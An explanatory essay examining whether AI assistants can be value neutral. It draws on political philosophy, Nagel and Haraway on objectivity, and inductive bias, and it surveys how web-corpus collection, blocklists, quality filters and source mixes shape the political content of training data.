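# Why a trained language model cannot be completely value neutral, and what can be achieved instead

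## What a claim of value neutrality means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies turn such models into assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them all sorts of questions, including political and moral ones. A value-neutral assistant would favour no moral, political or other evaluative outlook over another. A completely neutral one would do this in every output and in every respect. Some developers claim their products are neutral, some governments want to buy neutral assistants, and a number of researchers hold that no such assistant can exist, but these groups often mean different things by "neutral".

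### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks, "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" One assistant sets out the main arguments for and against a rise, at equal length, and stops there. Another summarises economists' findings on how past rises affected pay and employment, and makes no recommendation. A third says that this is a political question, declines to give an opinion, and suggests where to read more.

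A reasonable person could call any of these neutral, but each leaves something out. A value is a standard people use to judge one outcome or way of acting as better or fairer than another. The values that bear on the minimum wage include concern for the earnings of the low-paid, the prospects of workers whom firms might stop hiring, and the freedom of employers and employees to agree their own terms. Two people who accept every published estimate can still give opposite answers because they weigh these values differently.

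The survey of arguments assumes that there are two sides. It may leave out the views of readers who would abolish the minimum wage altogether, or who would have unions and employers settle pay industry by industry. The research summary treats only pay and employment as relevant outcomes, so it leaves out the objection from freedom of contract. Even a bare fact can tilt an answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much of a budget should go to schools. Readers may take a reply that states only the current share as approval of it.

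Fisher and colleagues, drawing on political philosophy, argue that taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger, even though refusal looks like the safest option. A single refusal to one user probably has too little of this effect to be worth measuring, but the same refusal to millions of users matters more because it leaves them with whatever they already believed or come across next.

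### Aim, effect and procedure

Political philosophers have asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and the distinctions they drew also apply to language models.

Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour a side. An assistant has it if the people who built it did not set out to persuade users to support or oppose a higher minimum wage. Neutrality of effect means not benefiting a side, whatever anyone intended. Neutrality of procedure means applying the same rule to every side. For example, if the assistant surveys arguments when a user asks about raising the minimum wage, it also surveys them when a user asks about scrapping it.

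A policy can be neutral in one of these three senses but not in the others. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* gives the example of legislators who grant one church official status because they expect citizens to respect the state more if it is associated with the majority's religion. The legislators have no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true, so their aim is neutral between religions, but giving one church official preference clearly breaches neutrality. Similarly, an AI company that tuned its assistant towards the majority's politics because the majority buys more subscriptions could truthfully deny any wish to advance those politics, even though the assistant would favour them.

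Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault. Patten points out that almost no policy is neutral by this standard, because even basic liberties make it harder to sustain ways of living that few people would freely choose. It is also unclear which effects to count, because an outlook can do well by gaining adherents or by becoming easier to live by, and one can happen without the other. Finally, any judgement of effect needs a baseline. For an assistant, that might be a world without assistants, a search engine, or last year's model, and the conclusion could depend on which one is chosen.

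Patten's example for procedure is a public field that a local authority opens to any group that signs up. Softball players and cricketers have the same right to use it, but if hardly anyone in the town plays cricket, the softball players get their games and the cricketers never raise a team. Patten calls this equal treatment, despite the lopsided results, neutrality of treatment, and that is what "neutrality of procedure" means here. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work shaped this debate, used the procedural label for a stricter standard, under which a procedure must be justifiable without appeal to any moral values, or by appeal only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency.

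Rawls claimed that his theory of justice was neutral in aim but not in procedure or effect, as Klosko reports in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*. He thought neutrality of effect was impossible because any just constitution influences which outlooks last and win followers, and he saw no point in trying to cancel that influence. For example, a religion that can survive only by controlling the state will shrink under a constitution that guarantees liberty of conscience. Rawls thought some of these losses were regrettable, but he did not think they were unjust merely because they happened.

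Dai and Xiao (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Embracing Contradiction*, and it is hard to reject in the case of language models. An accurate account of the research on minimum wages will change some readers' minds, and not necessarily in equal numbers each way. An answer could leave everyone's opinion unchanged only if nobody learned anything relevant from it.

How much this matters depends on how demanding a version of neutrality one has in mind. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's version, on which a state is neutral only if people have an equal prospect of realising whatever idea of the good they choose, but settles for a reasonable opportunity instead. Most defenders of neutrality go further and leave effects out of the definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political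 Philosophy*, which also cites an argument by Wall that they do so too quickly. Wall's objection has some force for AI assistants. Equal effects may be unachievable, but a developer who learned that its product was steadily moving a large public in one direction could hardly treat that as irrelevant.

Fisher and colleagues hold that the abstract principles apply to private developers as well as to states. The definitions apply to both, but it is less certain that developers have a duty to be neutral. Patten grounds that duty in fairness to citizens whom the state taxes and coerces, and says that this reason does not bind individuals in the same way. A company needs its own reasons to build a neutral assistant, though it may have good ones.

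### How developers make an assistant

Developers of a language model begin by collecting web pages, books, articles, computer code and forum discussions, which together contain more text than any person could read. They then filter this text, removing duplicates and whatever they judge to be harmful or of poor quality.

In pretraining, the first training stage, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions. Given the question about the minimum wage, it might produce a newspaper column, an argument between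 strangers or the next item on an opinion poll.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers. They also have people or other models compare two answers and pick the better one, then adjust the model towards the kind of answer preferred. When the raters are people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers also have a model criticise and revise answers using written principles. Someone has to choose the examples, instruct the raters and draft the principles, and the answers they judge may well include one to the minimum-wage question.

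The finished model then runs under system instructions, which the developer or a business using the model places before the user's message. Users usually do not see these instructions. A single line, such as "do not give opinions on political topics", can make the model refuse instead of giving the research summary, without any further training.

The last step is sampling. The model supplies only probabilities, and a separate procedure picks a token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose users insist on a one-word answer to a question about the minimum wage, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. At those odds, about six users in ten will get "Yes". But operators can change the odds with a setting called temperature (T), which has no political content. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature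 of 0.5, the split becomes roughly 69 to 31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 100%, and nearly all users get "Yes".

Splitting its answers evenly between two sides would not make a model completely neutral either, because complete neutrality covers every output. Fisher and colleagues observe that a model could be neutral in expectation and still biased in a given instance. A model that answers "Yes" and "No" equally often might be neutral across its answers taken together, but each user who demands one word still receives an answer that takes a side. In longer replies, an opening "Yes" also makes a paragraph of supporting reasons more likely, because the model predicts each token from everything before it.

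### Impossible in what sense?

Someone who says that neutral AI is impossible may mean that nothing, human or machine, could satisfy the idea of neutrality. They may instead mean that nothing that learns from human text could satisfy it, or only that current methods have not achieved it. These claims need quite different support.

The conceptual claim needs an argument, which no experiment can replace. Dai and Xiao make the claim precise by defining a set of pass-or-fail tests for the same concept as inconsistent if, trivial cases aside, no possible model passes them all. Their clearest example comes from research on fairness. Suppose a tool flags loan applicants who are likely to default, and it is used on two groups, one in which 50% default and one in which 20% do. In both groups, 80% of the people flagged go on to default, and the tool misses 20% of the defaulters. The tool must then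 wrongly flag 20% of the reliable borrowers in the first group and only 5% in the second. This follows from arithmetic, so no engineering can avoid it unless prediction is perfect or the groups default at the same rate.

Dai and Xiao offer no derivation of this kind for political neutrality. They rely on what Rawls and Raz concluded about states, so the conceptual claim is only as strong as the philosophical reasoning behind it. Fisher and colleagues add to that reasoning. They argue that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and that the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral either, since moderate views are political views.

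The point about tolerance is a sound objection to complete neutrality, because any policy built on tolerance disadvantages outlooks that reject it. It is a weaker objection to narrower kinds of neutrality. A country can stay neutral in a quarrel between two neighbours for entirely non-neutral reasons, such as keeping a third neighbour's friendship, and Patten uses a case like this to defend a neutrality that rests openly on non-neutral values. He accepts that ways of life hostile to other people's self-determination then have no claim to neutral treatment. An assistant whose neutrality rested on such values could still be neutral about the minimum wage. The point about the middle of the spectrum counts against an assistant that recommends a moderate rise, though not obviously against one that surveys the arguments.

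Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully evaluate neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have certified a system as neutral, but it doesn't rule out that a neutral system could exist without certification.

To prove that no model trained on human text could be neutral, one would have to show that every possible collection of human writing favours some outlook, and that no later training, instruction or filter could remove that bias. Fisher and colleagues make a narrower technical argument, which concerns present methods despite the paper's title. They argue that datasets and human raters may carry bias, often unintended and sometimes deliberate, and that sampling introduces chance. They call neutrality "currently technically impossible" and the removal of bias an unsolved research problem.

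Measurement can settle only the claims about present methods. A model has a slant if its answers tilt systematically towards one political side on a stated measure. A slant in one model shows that this model falls short on that measure. It does not show that learning from human text always leaves a tilt, since another developer using different text and raters might do better, and it does not show that the concept of value neutrality is incoherent. A slant in every model on the market would show that no developer has yet succeeded. A perfect score would not refute the conceptual claim either, because whoever wrote the test had to decide which questions to ask and what would count as the midpoint. It would be some evidence against the claim about human text, although a defender of that claim could always reply that the test left out the questions that would have revealed the tilt.

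### Who has to judge

The people who must decide whether an assistant is neutral have different information about it. Developers know what they intended, which training text they kept and what they told their raters, so they are best placed to say whether they aimed for neutrality. But they are also selling the product, and outsiders can't reliably check what developers say they intended.

People outside the company who test a model usually work from its answers. For example, they can request one essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and another against it, then compare the two. Procedural neutrality is therefore the kind that outsiders can check most easily, provided they can define equal treatment. Word counts are easy to compare, but deciding whether two essays argue equally well takes judgement, which the tester's politics may affect.

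Public buyers have to write neutrality into their contracts, as US federal agencies now do under rules on neutral AI, so they need a definition that a supplier can meet and an official can verify. A government is an awkward judge of neutrality because it is a party to many of the disputes on which it wants the assistant to be neutral.

Most of the people who judge a model's neutrality are its users, and they have the least information, because each sees their own conversation but not the reply a political opponent received to the mirror-image question. Fisher and colleagues note that what looks neutral from one cultural or ideological position can look biased from another, and they cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. Users may therefore consider an assistant fair mainly because it agrees with them.

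## Choosing a standpoint and the "view from nowhere" objection

Everyone who builds or judges an assistant does so from some position. Many critics conclude from this that an assistant cannot be neutral, because it would have to speak from no position at all, and nothing can do that. They call this impossible position "the view from nowhere", borrowing the title of a book by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used the phrase quite differently.

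### Nagel's account of objectivity

Nagel set out his account of objectivity in three Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), and developed it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He treats objectivity as a method of understanding. To get a more objective view of something, a person steps back from her present view and forms a new one that includes both the thing and her old view of it. She can then treat the old view as an appearance to confirm or correct, and she can repeat the step. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes people detaching themselves in this way from their own viewpoint and from those of their community, nation and species.

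Suppose a café owner believes that a higher minimum wage would be a disaster. She notices that she believes this partly because wages are her largest cost. She then looks at how other firms in her town did after the last increase, and later at national figures. At each stage she can explain why her earlier view seemed right to her, and sometimes why it was wrong.

This method has been most successful in physics. People began with how things look and feel, and worked out that objects cause these appearances by acting on human bodies. They then described the objects without mentioning the appearances. Nagel points out that creatures with entirely different senses could share the resulting theory if they could reason and do mathematics.

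But physicists who use this method set aside how things appear in order to describe what causes the appearances, so their theories contain no account of experience. Nagel concludes that no intelligence, however powerful, could form a complete objective view of reality. He also warns against false objectification, in which someone steps back and believes she understands a thing better when she has only lost sight of part of it. The café owner can learn from the national figures how many people lost their jobs, but not what losing a job is like, which may matter to her decision.

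On this account, people can also be objective about points of view. They can see their own perspective as one among many, while recognising that all of them are perspectives. *A Passion for the Beyond*, the London Review of Books' review of the 1986 book, describes an objective account as an account of a point of view that is "not itself given from that point of view". An assistant attempts something similar when it explains why employers and trade unionists see the minimum wage differently.

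However, objectivity in this sense is not value neutrality. Nagel defends the objectivity of ethics and, as Sedivy (2009) notes in *Nagel*, argues against moral theories so detached that they deny values altogether. If he is right, someone who could reach a perfect view from nowhere might still find that one side of a moral dispute was correct.

### The charge against scientists, reporters and assistants

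In *Situated Knowledges*, a feminist essay on scientific objectivity, Haraway (1988) takes a much harsher view of detachment. She calls the claim to see "everything from nowhere" a "god trick", and argues that all seeing happens in a body or through an instrument. One of her examples is a set of magazine pictures of the outer planets, which were assembled from digital signals and had their colours enhanced, although they look like simple recordings. Such a picture can be accurate, but it still depends on its makers' choices.

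Haraway's main complaint is that no one can be held responsible for a claim that seems to come from nowhere, because nobody can ask who made it, with what tools and for what purpose. Others can question and correct people who say where they stand, which is why she writes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision".

Haraway is equally critical of relativism, which she describes as a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. This fairly describes an assistant that lists several opinions on every question without weighing them. She also rejects attempts to form a complete view by adding up partial ones. If she is right, training a model on everyone's writing does not make its answers represent all of those people's perspectives.

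A developer could accept all this without adopting Haraway's political commitments. She prefers the standpoints of subjugated people because she thinks they are the least likely to deny that all knowledge involves interpretation, though she adds that these standpoints are not innocent and need criticism like any other. She also wants knowledge that helps to build a world with less domination. A developer who adopted these commitments would favour one side in many disputes. Haraway's point about responsibility does not depend on them, and a conservative who wanted to know who had written an assistant's instructions could make the same point.

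Jay Rosen, who teaches journalism at New York University, used Nagel's phrase to criticise reporters for falsely claiming to have no standpoint. In PressThink's *What I Think I Know About Journalism* (2011), he wrote that the profession "went awry when it began to adopt the View from Nowhere". For example, a reporter covering a wage dispute might quote one employer and one union official, give them equal space, and claim to have no view. But the reporter still decided that the dispute was news, whom to interview, and whose quotation to put last. Rosen's criticism is consistent with Nagel's use of the phrase, because Nagel was describing a detachment that people can only partly achieve.

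Critics of AI assistants make a similar charge, which one can set out as an argument:

1. To answer a question, an assistant must include some things and leave out others.
2. Whatever determines what it includes amounts to a standpoint on what matters.
3. Every standpoint on what matters favours some evaluative outlooks over others.
4. Therefore every answer favours some outlook, and no assistant is completely value neutral.
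5. Therefore a company that presents its assistant as having no standpoint misleads its users.

The first premise is plainly true, and the second is close to true. Chance also affects what a model writes, but sampling mostly picks among words that training has made likely.

The third premise is too strong. An assistant that gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C has chosen one unit over others, but it is hard to name a moral or political outlook that gains from this. So the argument fails to show that every answer takes a side in a way that matters. Still, complete neutrality requires every output to be neutral, so a critic can rule it out by finding just one question on which every possible response favours someone.

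The last step depends on what the company claims. A company that publishes its assistant's instructions and explains which answers it told its raters to prefer still has a standpoint, but doesn't hide it.

### The midpoint, silence and tolerance

Fisher and colleagues go further and hold that some kind of position is unavoidable on every political topic. They give several reasons, some of which count more strongly against neutrality than others.

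The midpoint between two sides is itself a position. Suppose one party wants a minimum wage of $10 an hour and another wants $20. An assistant that recommends $15 is recommending a policy that both parties oppose. Whether $15 is halfway also depends on the scale. It is halfway in dollars, but going from $10 to $15 is a rise of 50%, while going from $15 to $20 is a rise of only 33%. If equal percentage rises count as equal steps, the halfway point is about $14.14. If a third party wants no minimum wage at all, no figure is equally far from 0, 10 and 20. Fisher and colleagues cite related work by Iwasa on why a policy cannot be equidistant from differing preferences. In practice, the party that wants $20 can also move the midpoint to $20 by asking for $30.

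This shows that an assistant cannot be neutral just by recommending the middle. Neutrality of aim is still possible, since the developer may not want to help any side, and so is neutrality of procedure, since the assistant can apply the rule "recommend the midpoint" to every side.

The argument that silence favours the stronger side is about the effects of silence. Fisher and colleagues cite authors who argue that inaction can make racism in the United States worse, and that a neutral stance in an international conflict often benefits the stronger nation. The reasoning is that refusing to help most harms those who most needed the help. Suppose an assistant refuses to write anyone campaign leaflets about the minimum wage. An employers' association with a publicity department writes its own, while a small group of cleaners gives up.

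But a refusal can also hurt the stronger side, as it would have if the association had planned to write ten thousand personal letters with the assistant and the cleaners had never heard of it. So the claim about silence describes only what usually happens, and it needs evidence in each case. Where the claim is true, the refusal is not neutral in effect, though it is still neutral in procedure because the assistant refused everyone under the same rule.

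The argument from tolerance is more damaging. Anyone who sets out to build a neutral assistant has reasons for doing so. Fisher and colleagues list several, including people's autonomy to make their own decisions, equal respect for all viewpoints, and the difficulty of knowing which viewpoint is best. Some people reject all three. For example, a believer who thinks that false religions endanger souls may object to an assistant describing several faiths in the same friendly tone, because that treats them equally.

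Suppose this believer asks the assistant whether opposing views deserve a hearing. If it presents the case for both answers, it acts as though they do. If it presents the case for only one answer, it favors that side. If it declines to discuss the matter, it denies both views a hearing, which some people will also object to. Every option fits some outlooks on the question better than others.

This does rule out complete neutrality, and better training methods would not change that. A company that wanted neutrality only because it sells well would have the same problem, because its assistant would have the same three options. But the believer may still be happy for the assistant to give both sides of the minimum-wage debate.

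### Why a learner needs assumptions

Another argument comes from machine learning theory. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without prior assumptions cannot generalise from the examples it has seen to cases it has not. He called these assumptions biases. Under his definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, a bias is anything that leads a learner to prefer one general rule to another, apart from how well the rules fit the examples.

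A small example shows why he was right. Suppose a program has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from three yes/no features: whether the cap is red, whether the cap has spots, and whether the stem has a ring. These features give eight kinds of mushroom, and an expert has labelled five. Rule A labels mushrooms with red caps poisonous and all others safe. Rule B labels mushrooms with red or spotted caps poisonous and all others safe.

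| Red | Spots | Ring | Expert's label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | Yes | No | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Yes | No | Yes | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| No | No | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| No | No | No | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | No | None | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Safe | Poisonous |
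| No | Yes | No | None | Safe | Poisonous |

Both rules fit everything the expert said, but they label two of the unlabelled kinds differently. Other rules fit too. A rule labels each of the eight kinds either poisonous or safe, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each label from the expert eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels leave 8.

These eight rules cover every possible combination of labels for the three unlabelled kinds. Four of the rules label the red mushroom with no spots and no ring as poisonous, and four label it as safe. The rules also split 4 to 4 on each of the other two kinds. Consistency with the examples alone therefore gives a program no basis for choosing either label for any kind the expert has not labelled. A sixth label would leave four rules, split 2 to 2 on each remaining kind. The ties continue until the expert has labelled all eight kinds and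 there are none left to predict.

The same problem is far larger for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so any collection of text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A model can continue a sentence nobody has written before only because its design and training method lead it to extend the patterns in its data in some ways rather than others.

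A program that learns its assumptions from data still needs a prior assumption. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) notes that experts typically supply a learner's assumptions by hand, and proposes a way to learn them automatically. Its central assumption is that the learner faces a set of related tasks.

### Is an assumption a value?

The need for assumptions would rule out value neutrality only if every such assumption were a value. Suppose the program selects Rule A because it is simpler. This assumes that simpler rules tend to work better, and people with opposite politics could easily agree on that. Some philosophers call simplicity a value in the sense of a standard for judging theories. Even the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in accepting scientific claims, allows such standards.

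Now suppose the programmer tells the program to label every unfamiliar mushroom poisonous, because eating a poisonous one is much worse than throwing away a safe one. This assumption does depend on a value, since it weighs one harm against another. Mitchell's definition covers both assumptions, because each is a basis for choosing between rules that fit the examples equally well. His argument proves that a learner needs some assumption, but not that the assumption must be moral or political.

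People who use his result to argue that every model is politically biased are therefore using "bias" in two senses. In the premise that every learner needs a bias, the word means an assumption that goes beyond the data, but in the conclusion it means an unfair tilt towards one side. The LessWrong Wiki's *Inductive bias* makes this distinction. It describes the first kind as "a different technical meaning attached to the same word" and says there is nothing bad about it, because nobody could draw a conclusion from data without it.

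An assumption with no political content can still have political effects. Suppose a model learns mostly from articles about wage laws in rich countries, and its training method favours simple patterns. It may then apply the same pattern to a poor country where most people work without a formal contract, which would give misleading support to one side of the debate there. That would be a failure of neutrality of effect. The mushroom example can't show whether this happens, so actual models have to be tested.

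### Why some standpoints are less partial than others

The best reply to all these arguments is that some standpoints are more partial than others. Nagel's method makes sense only if people can be more or less detached, and a New York Review of Books review of one of his earlier books describes the difference between subjective and objective as a matter of degree. Haraway opposes the view from nowhere but insists that "not just any partial perspective will do". Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about political neutrality. They quote Raz's remark that one can deviate from complete neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent", and propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. In machine learning, Gordon and desJardins treat selecting and evaluating biases as a critical task, which would make little sense if all biases were equally good.

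Suppose two assistants are asked whether to raise the minimum wage. The first gives only the arguments in favour. The second presents those arguments equally well and makes the case against with the same care. Both developers had to decide what to include, so both answers come from a standpoint, but supporters and opponents of a rise could agree that the second is less partial.

Whoever ranks the two answers must also have a standpoint, as a critic may point out. But the people comparing them need only some common ground, not a view from nowhere. A reader can notice that an answer omits an important argument without knowing what a complete answer would contain, just as the café owner could correct one mistake without first removing all the others.

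Some pairs of answers are harder to rank. Suppose one assistant explains the effects on small firms but leaves out the objection from freedom of contract, and another does the reverse. Which answer is less partial depends on which omission matters more, and people will judge that partly by their values. Comparing the one-sided answer with the two-sided one avoids this problem, because the two-sided answer keeps everything in the other and adds what was missing. Even so, this comparison will not persuade someone who thinks the case against a higher minimum wage deserves no hearing.

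## Selecting and filtering the training text

The choices that give a language model its standpoint start with the selection of its training text. Every step in collecting and filtering that text makes some people's writing more common in the finished collection, called the corpus, and other people's rarer.

### Sources and languages

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. It is enormous but not a representative sample of what people think. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a popular corpus filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They traced 51.3% of a sample of its pages to servers in the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to who wrote a page, since many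 sites rent servers abroad, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Website owners also affect what a developer can collect, because they can ask crawlers, the programs that gather pages, to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the instructions that 3,668 news outlets gave OpenAI's crawler. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, they found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

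They also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, another corpus from Common Crawl. The share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of hyperpartisan content rose by 28.8% on the right and 18.6% on the left, relative to 2020. Blocking may not be the only cause, since the web also changed over those five years. Respecting site owners' wishes and keeping the political mix steady are both reasonable aims, but they conflict here. A developer can train without the blocked text, ignore the owners' wishes, or pay for access, as OpenAI has done with some newspapers.

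Filtering by language removes even more text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that its language filter discarded about half of all documents because they were not in English. C4 includes only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that these detectors are unreliable for minority dialects and for languages with little text online, so filtering tends to remove both. A lower threshold would let in more dialect, but also more garbled text.

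### Duplicates and blocklists

Removing duplicates changes how much weight each source gets in training, even though developers have good technical reasons for it, such as saving computing time. Suppose 400 websites reprint an employers' federation's press release against a higher minimum wage. If the developer keeps every copy, the model trains on the federation's argument 400 times. If the developer keeps one, the release gets no more weight than a blog post that nobody shared. Keeping every copy favours organisations that are good at getting reprinted, while keeping only one discards evidence of how widely an argument circulated.

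Blocklists remove pages by their address or their words. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups and judged only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, to be largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law and politics. Several of the deleted pages that mentioned gay people were about same-sex marriage.

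The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. These figures depend heavily on the classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) showed native speakers a sample of the C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

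Later developers have used longer lists, such as RefinedWeb's list of 4.6 million web domains. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter for adult content in the OSCAR corpus, based on a list that schools use to control internet access. A list that suits a classroom may be too strict for an assistant that adults will ask about sexual health. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

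Without a blocklist, C4 would have 395 million pages instead of 365 million. The additional pages would include medical and legal text as well as pornography and abuse, so a developer has to decide how much abuse to accept for the sake of the medical and legal text.

### Quality filters

OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 (2020) to distinguish reference texts, including Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, tended to score higher.

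Each of these effects was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, and school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. The filter also gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so its scores did not indicate accuracy.

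Many developers now use a language model to judge which text to keep. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes this process for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The makers trained a smaller model to reproduce the scores and kept only pages with a score of at least 3, which removed about 92% of the original data.

"Educational" is a narrower standard than "good" and may be easier to apply. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that a model scored pages inconsistently when asked about quality in general, and attributes this to the ambiguity of the term. But the narrower standard still rewards a certain style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

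Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including some that use a language model as judge, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. The dialect appeared in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents, compared with 0.18% in a lightly filtered corpus. Two of the three exceptions were filters whose makers had used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, so resemblance to Wikipedia does not fully explain the disparity. Among texts in the dialect, most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday speech higher than song lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are scarce online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

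A developer who defines quality as whatever makes the model work better still has to choose a model size and a test, and choosing the test means deciding which abilities matter. The better dataset can depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The FineWeb-Edu model was 5.0 points more accurate when the models had 240 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), but 4.4 points less accurate when they had one billion.

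### The mix of sources

After filtering, the developer decides how much of each source to use. GPT-3's training mix was about 60% Common Crawl, 22% web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Raising the share of Reddit-linked pages gives more influence to the people who post on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues note that in 2016, 43% of Reddit's users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. They examined a public copy of an earlier corpus built from Reddit links and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents. The most common sites included large British and American news organisations.

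### How much of the text is political

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined result of these choices in the training data of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers chose these models because their training data did not overlap. They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main corpus for OLMo 3, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and text in languages other than English.

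Two language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one label was neutral, the document got the other label. If one label was left and the other right, one model's label took precedence. The neutral label covered nonpolitical documents as well as centrist ones.

| Data | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
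| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction set | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference set | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, but on average only 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.46% of those in the two post-training sets leaned either way.

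The classifier made errors that could push the ratios in either direction. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents, it found 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore think they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. The classifier could also mistake neutral documents for political ones. Only about 6% of Dolma 3 is political, compared with about 61% of the test articles, so even a low rate of such errors would matter. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning documents it found there. Its instructions also defined left and right by American parties and vocabulary, such as "estate tax" against "death tax".

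As a check, they counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three corpora that record web addresses. This supports the direction of the result but not its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list leaned left. The count also included only documents the classifier had marked as political.

### Does the text cause the model's opinions?

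Ceron and colleagues then compared each corpus with the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. They scored the corpus on each issue by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by their total. In The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54. They scored the models on 239 statements from European voting guides, asking about each one 2,160 times with different wordings and instructions.

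The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Pythia and The Pile had the weakest correlation, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

The correlation does not prove that the text caused the models' opinions, as Ceron and colleagues say. Each coefficient is calculated from only eight issues, and five of the seven model-data pairs involve versions of OLMo 3. The scores of the four pretraining corpora also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would tend to match a corpus it had never trained on about as well as its own. Something else could also have influenced both the text and the models, such as opinions common among both people who write online and those who prepare example answers.

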